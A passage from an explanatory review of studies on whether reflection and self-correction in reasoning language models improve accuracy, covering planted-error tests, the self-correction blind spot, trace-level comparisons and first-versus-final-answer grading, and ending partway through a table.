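With the models' own errors, explicit reflection rose about as steadily, but accuracy often barely rose. On GSM8K, the models objected to their own answers more and more often without getting much better at fixing them. Reflection may have helped more than this result suggests, because the choice of questions made improvement hard to detect. The researchers dropped any question that later checkpoints learned to solve, which left only questions too hard for even the best checkpoint at its first attempt.

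*Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) describes a recovery test that avoids this problem. Models continue from the beginnings of their own wrong answers. The test uses only the 131 questions that every model tested had answered both correctly and incorrectly in 32 attempts, so a failure to recover can't simply mean that the question was too hard for the model.

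### Whether "Wait" caused the corrections

To find out what the trigger contributed, the researchers compared three endings for the planted solutions in GSM8K-Platinum. One had no trigger, one had "Wait,", and one had "Wait, I made a mistake". Accuracy under "Wait," lay between the other two, and the researchers found that they could reproduce it with the formula

accuracy with "Wait," = e × B + (1 − e) × A.

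Here e is the share of answers after "Wait," that contain explicit reflection, and B is accuracy after "Wait, I made a mistake". A is the share of answers with no trigger that are right without explicit reflection.

Suppose e is 40%, B is 50% and A is 10%. The reflective answers contribute 0.4 × 50 = 20 points and the others 0.6 × 10 = 6 points, for an accuracy of 26%. If more pretraining raised e to 70% and changed nothing else, accuracy would rise to 38%. According to the researchers, a model that reflects after "Wait," does about as well as one told of the mistake, and a model that doesn't reflect does about as well as one given no trigger. They conclude that explicit reflection causes the gain in accuracy.

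Part of this conclusion is secure because the researchers chose the endings and applied them to the same questions and planted solutions. The endings therefore caused any difference in accuracy between them, and confounding by indication can't explain it.

The step from the trigger to reflection is weaker, because the researchers did not choose which answers would contain reflection after "Wait,". The model may reflect mostly where the mistake is easy to spot, and such mistakes may also be easy to fix. The formula can fit even then. Suppose that half the questions are easy and half are hard, with these invented accuracies:

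| Questions | No trigger | "Wait, I made a mistake" | "Wait," |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 20% | 60% | 60%, always reflects |
| Hard | 0% | 40% | 0%, never reflects |
| All | 10% | 50% | 30% |

With e at 50%, the formula also gives exactly 30%. But reflective answers are 60 points more accurate than unreflective ones, while reflecting itself raises accuracy by only 40 points on either kind of question. Predicting the total correctly therefore doesn't show that the reflective and unreflective answers each behave as the researchers describe.

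Adding "Wait, I made a mistake" to every answer avoids this selection, but it also gives the model a hint, because the solution does contain a mistake. The hint rules out $80 in the radiator problem and would reveal the answer to a yes-or-no question. Someone using a model normally doesn't know whether its solution is wrong, so B measures the benefit of checking plus the benefit of the hint.

The test is also limited because every planted solution is wrong. Accuracy before reflection is therefore zero, so in the formula for fix and break rates, the change in accuracy equals the fix rate and the break rate has no effect. A model that objected to everything would score as well as one that objected only to mistakes. A model with a fix rate of 40% and a break rate of 20% would gain 40 points on planted errors, but on ordinary answers that were 90% right, it would fix 4 in every 100 and break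 18. Models could plausibly doubt correct work in this way, because OLMo-3 sometimes wrote "wait" after correct beginnings too in the test by Kou and colleagues.

### The same error in a user's text and in the model's own

The models recovered from planted errors more readily than from their own, but the two tests used different questions, so the difference may not have been due to who made the error. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) kept the question and the error the same and changed only who appeared to have made the error.

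A chat model receives a conversation as one long text, with markers that show which parts are the user's and which are its own. In one version of Tsui's test, the user asks what 1 + 1 is and adds that the answer is 3. In the other, the user only asks the question, and the model continues a reply that already begins with the wrong answer. Tsui used 286 such trivial questions, 1,313 school mathematics solutions with inserted errors, and 448 solutions to harder problems, with errors that language models had made.

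Tsui defines the "self-correction blind spot" as

1 − (accuracy after its own error / accuracy after the user's error).

A model that recovers from 80% of users' errors and 20% of its own has a blind spot of 75%, because its recovery rate is 75% lower for its own errors. The average blind spot was 64.5% across 14 models without special training in reasoning. Appending "Wait" to the wrong reply reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. The table shows average accuracy.

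| Where the error stands | Trivial questions | School mathematics | Harder mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's message | 91.0% | 88.1% | 62.0% |
| Model's reply | 49.9% | 18.3% | 20.0% |
| Model's reply, then "Wait" | 95.7% | 79.6% | 50.4% |
| Model's reply, then "But" | 92.2% | 61.1% | 43.0% |
| Model's reply, then "However" | 89.7% | 60.2% | 43.8% |

Tsui traces the difference to training data. Replies in ordinary SFT collections are polished, and in all five that Tsui examined, the typical example contained no correcting word such as "wait" or "hold on". In two large collections of reasoning traces, the typical example contained 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. A model trained on polished replies learns to continue its own text as if it were right, but it is more likely to produce a correction after a user's mistake.

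Even before SFT, a model can favour answers that are consistent with the preceding reasoning. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* compared the probabilities OLMo-2 assigned to a right and a wrong final answer after faulty reasoning. The model gave a higher probability to the wrong answer, which matched the reasoning, though this preference weakened with training and nearly vanished in some of the largest checkpoints.

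Two interventions support Tsui's explanation. First, Tsui fine-tuned a small Llama model on 5,306 reasoning traces, almost none of them mathematical, and its blind spot shrank by 76.0%. On school mathematics, its accuracy after its own errors rose from 1.9% to 36.3%. A smaller part of the reduction came from a fall in its accuracy after users' errors, from 65.2% to 55.6%.

The second intervention altered the model's internal activity, the numbers it computes as it reads. Tsui measured the average difference in activity between errors in the model's reply and errors in the user's message, then shifted the activity towards the pattern for a user's message without changing the text. On school mathematics, the Llama model's accuracy after its own errors rose from 1.9% to as much as 31.4%, while random shifts of the same size had almost no effect. So recovery depends partly on whether the model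 represents the error as its own. Appending "Wait" hardly moved the activity in this direction, so the word must work in another way. Tsui suggests that models learn from pretraining text that people tend to take a second look after using such words.

The comparison isn't perfectly even, though. After a user's error, the model starts a new reply and can solve the problem from scratch, which would count as recovery even if it never examined the error. After its own error, it has to change course partway through a reply. In the 1 + 1 example, the model ended its reply after the wrong answer, and an appended word would have made it keep writing. All three words that Tsui tried signal a change of direction, so the results don't show how much it would have helped just to make the model continue.

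In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) also varied the apparent source of a wrong claim. They left the claim in the model's earlier thoughts and repeated it word for word in a message labelled as coming from the user, a calculator or a stored memory. Models then explicitly rejected the claim far more often. The most effective label significantly increased the rejection rate in 10 of 12 combinations of model and task, by 23 to 93 percentage points.

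Part of that increase came from setting the claim apart from the surrounding text. In one model, putting the repeated claim in brackets or similar marks led to more corrections even without a named source, and adding a source label increased them further. Final accuracy did not improve in the same way, because models often worked out the right answer without mentioning the wrong claim. Counting only stated corrections can therefore make a model appear to miss an error that doesn't affect its answer.

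The blind spot also explains much less about the errors models make themselves. Tsui took mistakes that small models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as a user's. The models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them, so they failed to fix most of these mistakes whether they appeared in the model's own output or in a user's message.

### Recovery from inserted errors in reasoning models

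The reasoning models that Tsui tested had a small blind spot or none. Appending "Wait" to the replies of DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, raised its average accuracy on the planted errors from 56.7% to 90.2%. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 90.8%. The test only measures what happens after a planted mistake, so these scores don't show that the two models are equally good at mathematics.

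In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) inserted errors into nine reasoning models' own correct traces. They used 600 mathematics problems that every model had solved, changed one step at one of five points in the trace, and let the model continue eight times. The models nearly always recovered. Expressions of doubt, which normally make up 15.3% of sentences, became more common just after the error and returned to normal within about five sentences.

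This kind of recovery is a form of robustness, the ability to reach an answer despite a disturbance, and is related to resisting a misleading prompt. The models could already solve the problems, so "Wait" could add little. On logic puzzles, appending it after a wrong step or a false fact raised the share of puzzles that models solved in most attempts by at most about one percentage point. Appending it after the start of an unrelated line of thought raised that share by 6.6 to 20.5 points.

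In the same experiment, von Recum and colleagues also inserted correct steps written by another model, which provides some information about harm that tests with only wrong solutions can't. Appending "Wait" after the correct steps changed the share of puzzles solved by between −0.04 and +0.57 points, so it did no visible harm on puzzles that the models could solve reliably.

They also had another model paraphrase the trace up to a chosen point. The share of later sentences expressing doubt fell to 7.6%, and accuracy dropped more consistently than after any other change. This fits their view that doubt helps models recover, but the loss of doubt may not have caused the drop in accuracy. Paraphrasing also changed the style of the earlier text and, in several models, made the rest of the trace much shorter.

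Models recover much less well when the inserted text is a whole wrong solution. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested reasoning models of 7 to 70 billion parameters by giving them either complete traces from a weaker model that ended in a wrong answer or traces that solved a slightly altered question. Accuracy fell sharply in both cases. Appending "But wait, let me think again" raised it by 15 to 34 percentage points, but at best to only about half its normal level. Telling the models in the prompt to look for mistakes changed accuracy by between −5 and +2 points.

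Some of these failures contained plenty of reflection. Yang and colleagues inserted the opening of a trace about an unrelated question and read 30 of the largest model's failures. In 29 of them, the model reconsidered at least once, but it checked details of the unrelated problem without identifying it as the wrong one. In 16 of 30 successes, it identified its reasoning as being about a different question. Counting reflective passages would not separate the failures from the successes well, because the outcome depended on what the model checked.

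Models can also recover without visible reflection. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, inserted mistakes such as 3 + 4 = 6 into the reasoning traces of four models. On GSM8K problems, the three models that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's traces ended their own traces with a wrong result but still gave the right final answer in 55% to 78% of cases. They corrected the mistake openly in fewer than 6% of cases, while the fourth model, Qwen3-4B, corrected it openly in 42.7%.

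Phan and colleagues tested whether the pattern arose because the models ignored the trace and solved the problem again when writing the answer. In one test they hid the question, and in another they made the final answer begin with a phrase that referred back to the trace. The pattern persisted in both, which supports the idea behind implicit reflection, that a model may have detected an error even if it doesn't say so.

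The models rarely recovered in this way from their own mistakes. On GSM8K without inserted errors, the four models' traces ended in a wrong result on 4% to 18% of questions. By Phan and colleagues' counts, the final answer was correct in only about 5% to 11% of those cases. Part of the difference is probably that a researcher can insert a mistake into a problem the model would normally solve, whereas the model's own mistakes are concentrated in problems it finds hard.

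## Comparing traces that reflect more with traces that reflect less

Inserting an error tests whether a model can recover from a mistake the researcher chose. To see whether reflection is associated with right answers in ordinary use, researchers compare large numbers of traces that models wrote without interference. Two large comparisons seem to contradict each other. Nyandwi and colleagues found that traces containing a self-correction reach the right answer more often, even among traces by the same model on the same question. Feng and colleagues also compared traces in this way, and found that those with more checking usually reach the right answer less often.

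### Self-correction, doubt and Behavioral Lift

Nyandwi and colleagues collected 15,282 traces from 15 models with about 3 to 9 billion parameters. Eight of the models read only text and seven also read images. Each group answered questions from three benchmarks, which covered mathematics, logic, visual puzzles and specialist knowledge. GPT-4o judged whether each of nine behaviours was present in each trace.

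Self-correction and expressed doubt are both kinds of reflection. A trace contains self-correction if the model explicitly revises something it wrote earlier, and it contains expressed doubt if the model states that it is uncertain or confused. A trace as a whole has calibrated confidence if its wording is hesitant where the reasoning is weak and firm where it is strong.

For each behaviour b, the Behavioral Lift is

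Lift(b) = accuracy of traces with b − accuracy of traces without b.

The table gives the results for the text models, with all their traces pooled.

| Behaviour | Accuracy with it | Accuracy without it | Lift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated confidence | 99.6% | 20.0% | +79.6 |
| Self-correction | 71.3% | 58.9% | +12.4 |
| Testing hypotheses | 62.7% | 61.7% | +1.0 |
| Expressed doubt | 51.4% | 65.3% | −13.9 |

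Self-correction and doubt are far more common in reasoning models' traces than in those of the comparison models. Depending on the benchmark, doubt appeared in 25% to 85% of the reasoning models' traces and 4% to 28% of the comparison models' traces. Calibrated confidence was about equally common in both. The training that produces reasoning models therefore increases some behaviours that have little or no positive link with accuracy. In OLMo-3, the difference was already present after supervised fine-tuning, when the reasoning version corrected itself in 34.5% of traces and the ordinary version in 1.0%.

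Pooling the models distorts the Lift, though. Traces with doubt were less accurate than traces without it by 30.2 points among reasoning models that read images and by 24.8 points among the comparison models, but by only 16.1 points when all these models were pooled. Most traces with doubt came from reasoning models and most traces without it came from comparison models, so the pooled figure partly compares the two kinds of model.

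Nyandwi and colleagues removed this problem and the effect of question difficulty. They had a reasoning version and an ordinary version of Qwen3-4B each answer 250 MATH questions eight times. For each question where only some traces showed a behaviour, they calculated the difference in accuracy between traces with and without it, then averaged the differences.

| Behaviour | Reasoning version (points) | Ordinary version (points) |
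|---|---|---|
| Calibrated confidence | +30.5 | +51.8 |
| Self-correction | +26.7 | +7.8 |
| Testing hypotheses | +4.8 | +2.8 |
| Expressed doubt | +0.6 | −9.4 |

In the reasoning version, the negative link between doubt and accuracy disappeared, as would be expected if hard questions had caused both the doubt and the errors. The positive link between self-correction and accuracy remained. It is based on 132 questions and has a 95% confidence interval of 20.3 to 33.4 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

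Confounding by indication remains possible, and so does the opposite bias, in which attempts that are going well leave more room for checking. The second bias probably explains little of the self-correction result. In a sample of 300 reasoning-model traces, the first self-correction came about a third of the way through on average, and in 99% of traces it came before the model committed to an answer.

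If self-correction repairs mistakes, it should help most in traces that contain them. GPT-4o also marked failures such as invalid inferences and misread questions, and 4,778 traces had at least one. Among these, accuracy was about 39 percentage points higher in traces with self-correction than in traces without it. Where GPT-4o found no failure, models were right 96% to 99% of the time, which left almost no room for self-correction to improve accuracy.

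Comparing only traces with failures should reduce confounding by indication, because the model ran into trouble in all of them. But the way these traces are selected could exaggerate the gap. A trace with a right answer is included only if the judge finds a failure in it, which is easier if the model has written "that's not correct". A wrong answer is already enough for the judge to tell that something failed. The selected traces with right answers may therefore contain many self-corrections partly because self-corrections made them more likely to be selected.

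The Lift of self-correction was smaller in larger models. On mathematics questions with pictures, it fell from +30.0 points at 2 billion parameters to +14.2 at 4 billion and +5.9 at 32 billion for Qwen3-VL, a family of models that read images. These figures pool a reasoning version and an ordinary version of each size, which accounts for some of the fall. At 2 billion parameters, the reasoning version corrected itself in 64.0% of traces and was right 72.0% of the time, while the ordinary version corrected itself in 4.7% and was right 53.7% of the time. Even if self-correction had no link with accuracy in either version, the pooled Lift would be about +12 points, because most self-corrected traces would come from the more accurate version. At 32 billion, the two versions were almost equally accurate, at 83.3% and 81.7%, and the same calculation gives only about +1. The rest of the fall may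 be because a model that makes fewer mistakes has fewer to correct.

### A judge that knew the answer

GPT-4o was given the correct answer along with every trace, and this seems to have affected its labels for calibrated confidence. It labelled 84.7% of the right text traces calibrated, but only 0.6% of the wrong ones. By the study's own definition, a model shows calibrated confidence when it expresses doubt about its reasoning and then gets the question wrong. Models expressed doubt in 30.8% of the wrong traces, so GPT-4o should have labelled many of them calibrated. It probably treated any level of confidence as misplaced when the answer was wrong. If so, much of the 79.6-point Lift comes from the labelling.

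Nyandwi and colleagues reply that the label depends on more than the final answer. When a text model reached the right answer by bad reasoning, GPT-4o called the trace calibrated in only 3.4% of cases, compared with 95.9% when the reasoning was sound. This rules out the possibility that GPT-4o looked only at the answer. But GPT-4o judged soundness and calibration in the same response, so a poor overall impression of a trace could have lowered both.

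The labels for self-correction are much less lopsided. GPT-4o found self-correction in 46.6% of the right traces from text reasoning models and 29.7% of the wrong ones. For bias to explain the whole difference, GPT-4o would have had to miss more than a third of the self-corrections in wrong traces and none in right ones. People who checked 120 text traces agreed with 95.1% of its labels for the six main behaviours, so an error that large is unlikely unless the answer swayed them too. A smaller bias could still have inflated the difference.

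The study also flipped up to 20% of the labels at random, and the ranking of the behaviours hardly changed. That test can't detect whether the judge was influenced by the answer being right or wrong. Random errors pull every Lift towards zero, but a judge who credits traces with good behaviour because their answers are right pushes some Lifts away from zero.

Another experiment changed the model's instructions and measured its accuracy directly. The reasoning version of Qwen3-4B answered three sets of questions with no special instruction, with an instruction to express doubt at every step, and with an instruction to calibrate, meaning to match its confidence to its reasoning, use relevant subject knowledge and notice missing information. On MATH questions, its accuracy was 84.8% with no special instruction, 80.2% when told to doubt and 90.6% when told to calibrate. On mathematics questions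 from MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, the figures were 58.4%, 46.3% and 62.0%. On the third set, science questions, the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

The instructions caused these differences, so the experiment shows that telling a model to doubt everything can make it less accurate. It provides little evidence about the effect of doubt that arises because something looks wrong. The instruction raised the share of MATH traces with doubt from 55.0% to 97.6%, so many of the added doubts must have been about sound work. Each instruction also changed several behaviours at once, which is why Nyandwi and colleagues call the experiment preliminary.

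### More review, lower accuracy

Feng and colleagues tested ten reasoning models on 300 questions from American mathematics competitions and on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions. Each model answered each question 16 times. Software split every trace into chunks at phrases such as "wait" and "let me check", and a judge model, Llama 4 Maverick, labelled each chunk as progress or review. The review ratio is the share of a trace's characters in review chunks.

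This judge received only the chunk and up to ten chunks around it, without the correct answer, so it is much less open to the bias that could affect GPT-4o's labels. In 30 traces that the researchers labelled by hand, 64% of the text was review. The judge found about five sixths of that review and seldom mislabelled progress as review.

To remove differences between questions, the researchers subtracted the question's average from each trace's review ratio and did the same for correctness. Suppose that four traces on one question have review ratios of 20%, 30%, 50% and 60%, and that only the first two are right. The average ratio is 40%, so the adjusted ratios are −20, −10, +10 and +20 percentage points. If a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, average correctness is 0.5, and the adjusted values are +0.5, +0.5, −0.5 and −0.5. A harder question might have higher ratios and fewer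 right answers overall, but the subtraction removes both differences. The researchers then correlated the two sets of adjusted values across all questions, separately for each model. They left out questions that a model always got right or always got wrong, because these offer no comparison between right and wrong traces. A regression model that gave each question its own starting level produced matching results.

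In most of the models, longer traces and traces with a higher review ratio were less accurate. The pattern was strongest on hard mathematics. On easier questions the results were mixed, and some DeepSeek models were more accurate in traces with more review. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model from Anthropic, was the exception on mathematics as a whole, because its traces with more review were more accurate.

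The subtraction holds the question fixed, but not the temperature, which controls how random a model's choice of words is. Feng and colleagues mixed traces from four temperatures. A high temperature might make a model digress, recheck its work and get more answers wrong, which would link review with wrong answers even if review did no harm. Claude 3.7 was the only model run at a single temperature, because its thinking mode allows no other. It also had the opposite result on mathematics, which fits this explanation but could be a coincidence, since Claude differs from the other models in many ways. Repeating the analysis separately at each temperature would show how much of the pattern temperature explains.

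### Abandoned attempts

Length and review ratio might both be rough signs of something else, namely how much of a trace the model spent on approaches that led nowhere. To measure this, Feng and colleagues had Claude 3.7 turn each trace into a diagram, with one point for each step and lines showing which steps led to which. Claude marked each step as successful or failed, without seeing the correct answer. The failed-step fraction is

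failed-step fraction = number of failed steps / number of all steps.

"Failed" here means abandoned, not wrong. If 5 of a model's 20 steps go to an approach it later abandons, the fraction is 25%. If the model makes an arithmetic error and never corrects it, the fraction can be zero even though the final answer is wrong.

Traces with a lower failed-step fraction were more often correct in all ten models, on both mathematics and science, including for Claude 3.7, the model whose accuracy on mathematics rose with more review. The failed-step fraction also predicted accuracy better than either length or review ratio. How early the first failed step came made little or no difference.

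The result isn't clear evidence against reflection. A model usually abandons an approach after detecting that it isn't working, so the fraction measures detected problems. Its link with wrong answers may be another case of confounding by indication.

Feng and colleagues ran two experiments to test whether abandoned attempts cause wrong answers. In one, each model answered every question 64 times, and the researchers picked the trace with the lowest failed-step fraction. On the 2025 AIME, this was roughly 5 to 13 percentage points more accurate than picking a trace at random. The experiment shows that the fraction predicts accuracy, and it gives a practical way to choose an answer. Feng and colleagues also describe it as causal evidence, because they intervened on the rule for choosing an answer. But choosing among finished traces doesn't change what is in them, so the experiment does not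 show that abandoned attempts cause wrong answers.

A measure that predicts accuracy on one set of questions can also fail on another. In a repeat on 180 older competition questions, choosing the shortest trace, or the one with the least review, reduced Qwen's accuracy to zero. The researchers suspect that most of those questions were in Qwen's training data, which would make its traces unusual.

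The other experiment does change the traces. It used 80 wrong traces from DeepSeek-R1 and 160 from OpenAI's GPT-oss 120B. The researchers cut each trace off at the end of a failed branch, a run of steps the model later abandoned, and let the model continue from there eight times. In a second version, they deleted the branch and let the model continue from where the branch had begun. In a third, they replaced the branch with a short summary. They did all this for the first failed branch in each trace and again for the last.

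| Model and branch | Branch kept | Branch deleted | Branch summarised |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, first | 20.9% | 29.4% | 28.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1, last | 9.7% | 23.8% | 22.6% |
| GPT-oss 120B, first | 28.1% | 36.4% | 29.5% |
| GPT-oss 120B, last | 16.5% | 27.3% | 25.2% |

Deleting the failed branch raised accuracy by about 8 to 14 points. Since the researchers decided which text to delete, the deletion caused the gain. They conclude that a failed attempt biases what the model writes next, even after the model abandons it.

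However, the experiment only edited traces that had ended in wrong answers. In a trace that ended in a right answer, a failed branch may have helped, for instance by ruling out a tempting method, and deleting it might lead the model to try that method again. The experiment therefore measures how much deletion helps when the original answer was wrong, but it has no counterpart to the break rate because it doesn't test how often deletion would turn right answers wrong.

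Selecting wrong traces also makes the size of the gain hard to interpret. A wrong trace probably went off course somewhere, and the later the model resumes, the more likely it is to be past that point. In the table, with the branch kept, DeepSeek-R1 recovered in 20.9% of continuations after the first failed branch but in only 9.7% after the last. Deleting a branch moves the restart earlier, so deleting almost any stretch of a wrong trace might help. The experiment lacks a control that deletes an equally long stretch of steps the model did not abandon.

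Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, avoided this problem by adding failed attempts instead of deleting them. They chose questions that three strong open models each solved only some of the time. They gave 11 reasoning models these questions along with one or two of those models' wrong solutions, and told them to check each solution before writing their own. They compared each model's accuracy with its accuracy on the same questions with no solution in the prompt, so neither measurement depended on the model having already failed.

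Accuracy on competition mathematics fell by around 10 to 20 points for most of the open models, and by more for some. On ten questions from the 2024 AIME, one wrong solution reduced GPT-oss 20B's accuracy from 51.9% to 17.5% and GPT-oss 120B's from 66.3% to 43.8%. The strongest models were much less affected. Gemini 3 Pro stayed at 98.8%, and GPT-5 fell from 88.8% to 88.1%.

Accuracy usually fell even when the prompt stated that the solution it contained was wrong. Cheng and colleagues directly compared the structure of solutions in a version of Countdown where the target is always 24. Models' attempts resembled the wrong solution more when it was in the prompt than when they started from scratch. This supports the claim that failed attempts make similar errors more likely in later reasoning. However, the wrong solutions were supplied in the prompt and came from a fixed set of models, so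 the effect of a model's own abandoned attempt within a trace may be larger or smaller.

Neither experiment removes reflection alone. Deleting a failed branch removes both the mistake and any checking that exposed it, so the comparison is with a model that never made the mistake. Judging the value of reflection requires a comparison with a model that made the same mistake and didn't notice. Abandoning a failed attempt can be far better than continuing with it, even though the attempt can do lasting harm.

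### What reflection reveals about individual steps

Reflection may also indicate whether a step is right. In *ReasoningFlow*, Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) divided 1,260 traces from five models into about 248,000 steps and recorded how the steps were connected. They used a language model to label each comment a model made on its own earlier steps as positive, uncertain or negative. Another judge decided whether the earlier step was logically correct, based only on what came before that step, so the later comment couldn't influence the judgement.

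Phrases such as "looks good" and "this seems off" give some indication of whether a reasoning step is correct. In three reasoning models' answers to mathematics and science questions, steps with a positive comment were correct 78.1% of the time, compared with 66.2% for steps with an uncertain comment and 45.6% for steps with a negative one.

Models' comments on their own steps are still an unreliable guide to whether those steps are correct. Almost half of the steps they commented on negatively were correct, and more than a fifth of the steps they endorsed were wrong. The size of the difference also depends on which model does the labelling. For DeepSeek-R1's answers to AIME questions, the gap between endorsed and rejected steps was 29 points with labels from Gemini models and 15 with labels from GPT-5.1. When people reviewed 153 supposed errors, they judged that about a fifth were not errors.

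A reader can learn from a comment that a step is more likely to be wrong, even if the comment doesn't improve the answer. Doubt affects accuracy only if the model acts on it. If the model writes "I'm not sure about this" and goes on using the same step, the answer stays the same.

Lee and colleagues also looked at cases where models explicitly corrected a step soon after writing it. The original steps were correct 64% of the time and their replacements 84%. If each correction replaced one step, at least 20 of every 100 corrections turned a wrong step into a right one, and more did if some corrections made right steps wrong. The replacements also contributed to a correct final answer more often, in 20% of cases against 5% for the originals. Each original and its replacement came from the same model working on the same question, so differences between models or questions can't explain the improvement.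 But the comparison doesn't show how many of these errors the model would have caught later without the early correction.

On average, the reasoning models did not use 79.6% of the erroneous steps in their traces to derive their final answer, and only 14.4% led to a wrong answer. The researchers read 30 of the unused errors. In 40% of them the model had switched to a different approach, and in 33% it had checked the step and corrected it. In these cases at least, reflection seems to have kept the model from using a mistake.

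That does not necessarily contradict the finding that abandoned attempts do harm. "Unused" here means that no later step leading to the answer cites the error as a reason, and text can influence a model without being cited. Lee and colleagues tested this by hiding one step at a time from the model and measuring how much its predictions of later steps changed. The steps with the most influence were often not the ones that later text was logically connected to.

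### Why the within-question results differ

The two studies that compared traces for the same question disagree partly because they used different questions. In Nyandwi and colleagues' study, about 88% of the reasoning model's traces ended in a right answer, so the questions were mostly easy for it. Feng and colleagues found a negative link mainly on hard competition problems, and on easier ones they sometimes found a positive link, as Nyandwi and colleagues did. Some of the difference may also come from bias in a judge that had seen the correct answer.

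More importantly, they measured different things. GPT-4o recorded whether a trace contained at least one revision of an earlier statement, so even long rechecking didn't count unless it led to a revision. The review ratio counts all the text spent on checking and restating, whether or not anything changes. The failed-step fraction is the share of the work that the model abandoned. A trace that fixes a slip in one sentence therefore contains a self-correction but scores low on the other two measures.

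An invented example shows how all these results could be true of the same traces. A model attempts one question 100 times. In 60 attempts it has no trouble, in 20 it makes a mistake it can correct, and in the other 20 it meets an obstacle it can't overcome.

| What happens | Attempts | Right | Reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trouble | 60 | 54 | None |
| A slip the model can repair | 20 | 16 | One short correction |
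| An obstacle it can't get past | 20 | 2 | Long rechecking and abandoned approaches |

Attempts with a correction are right 80% of the time, compared with 70% for the others, so self-correction has a Lift of +10 points. Attempts with long rechecking are right 10% of the time, compared with 87.5% for the others, so a high review ratio and a high failed-step fraction are both associated with wrong answers. Suppose that all 16 right answers in the second row would have been wrong without the correction, and that the long rechecking in the third row changed nothing. Corrections would then help far more than their Lift indicates, and rechecking would look harmful only because it happens when the model is stuck. But the table could look the same if long rechecking had turned some right answers into wrong ones, and we can't tell from the counts alone which happened.

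Some evidence suggests that real traces follow this pattern. *The Shape of Overthinking* (2026) found that a single early repair is often compatible with a right answer, while clusters of backtracking later in the trace are associated with wrong ones. The same contrast appeared in other collections of traces, although how much it improved predictions based on simpler measures, such as length, varied between collections.

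## The answer before reflection and the answer after it

Kang and colleagues graded each trace twice, at its first answer and at its last. Both grades come from one attempt at one question, so neither the question's difficulty nor trouble earlier in the attempt can explain a difference between them. This comes closer than comparing different traces to showing how accurate a reflective trace would have been without its reflection.

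They tested eight reasoning models with between 7 and 685 billion parameters. Developers had trained some of these with RL and others by SFT on a stronger model's traces. Each model wrote 3,427 traces: 32 for each of the 60 questions in the 2024 and 2025 AIME; four for each of 83 questions from the AMC, an easier American competition; and one for each of 675 questions from Olympiad Bench and 500 from MATH.

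### Five ways an answer can change

The model that marked the candidate answers in each trace could complete an unfinished answer only if the remaining step was trivial. For example, if a question asked for the remainder after dividing by 1,000 and a line reached 2,016, the model marked 16 as the candidate. A restated answer counted as a new candidate. Kang and colleagues repeated the extraction with two models and two sets of instructions, and the first candidate appeared at similar points in all four combinations.

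Everything after the first candidate counts as reflection. Each stretch of text between two candidates belongs to one of five types.

| Earlier candidate | Next candidate | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Confirmatory |
| Wrong | The same wrong answer | Confirmatory |
| Wrong | Right | Corrective |
| Wrong | A different wrong answer | Neither |
| Right | Wrong | Neither |

The candidate answers in the pen trace are 12, 13 and 13, so the first reflection is corrective and the second is confirmatory. In real traces, over 90% of reflections were confirmatory, and for most models under 2% were corrective.

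Those percentages may understate how useful reflection is, because only a wrong answer can be corrected and most first answers were right. Suppose a model writes 100 traces, each with a first answer and four reflections that each give another answer, for 400 reflections in total. In 90 traces, every answer is right. In 5, the first answer is wrong and the other four are right. In the last 5, all five answers are the same wrong one. Only 5 of the 400 reflections, or 1.25%, are corrective, but they fix half of the wrong first answers.

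### What the text after the first answer adds

A better measure is the difference in accuracy between first and final answers. Averaged over the five sets of questions, final answers were more accurate by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points, depending on the model. Kang and colleagues report that the text after the first answer took up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens, but the average token counts they list give a lower range, about 15% to 41%.

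The table shows their results averaged over the eight models. The last column is the gain divided by the share of first answers that were wrong. This is the lowest fix rate that could have produced the gain, and the true rate is higher if reflection also made some right answers wrong.

| Questions | First answer right | Final answer right | Gain (points) | Lowest possible fix rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
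| AIME 2024 | 73.2% | 73.8% | +0.6 | 2% |
| AIME 2025 | 62.1% | 64.2% | +2.1 | 5% |
| AMC | 88.4% | 89.0% | +0.6 | 5% |
| Olympiad Bench | 69.2% | 75.1% | +5.9 | 19% |
| MATH | 90.9% | 94.7% | +3.8 | 42% |

On the MATH questions, accuracy rose by less than four points after reflection, which was enough to remove about two fifths of the errors. On the AIME, where first answers were wrong much more often, reflection corrected few of the errors on balance. This may be because a model that can't solve a problem usually can't recognise a wrong solution to it either.

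The larger gains may be partly an artefact of how answers were extracted. Human checkers rejected about 6% of the extracted candidates. If the extractor records an intermediate result as an answer, the trace appears to start with a wrong answer and then correct it. On MATH, an error rate of that size could account for much of the gain. Some questions also require every solution to an equation, and a model that writes down one solution and then finds the others would appear to have corrected itself.

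Reflection also sometimes lowered accuracy. One 7-billion-parameter model fell from 53.3% to 52.1% on the 2024 AIME, and an 8-billion-parameter model fell from 92.8% to 90.7% on the AMC. *FoE* (Jiang, Dong and colleagues) argues that a reasoning model's first solution is the best one and that later alternatives can be harmful. The averages in the table don't support that as a general rule, since final answers were at least slightly more accurate than first ones on all five sets.

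### Stopping at the first answer

Grading a model's first candidate answer shows what it would have scored without further reflection only if it would have given the same answer when stopped there. Kang and colleagues tested this on one of the eight models, Qwen3-8B. They trained a small model to detect candidate answers as Qwen3-8B wrote them, and ended the trace at the first one. Average accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%, close to the 81.2% that Qwen3-8B's first candidates had scored in the earlier analysis. Because the researchers decided when to stop, the missing text must have caused Qwen3-8B's loss of nearly four points. Stopping at the first candidate saved 29.9% of the tokens.

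They then tried to keep the useful reflection. A second small model read only the question and predicted whether a trace for it was likely to contain a correction. If so, Qwen3-8B could continue to its third candidate answer. This reduced the token saving to 24.5% and the accuracy loss to 2.9 points on average.

| Questions | Full trace | Stopped early | Change (points) | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
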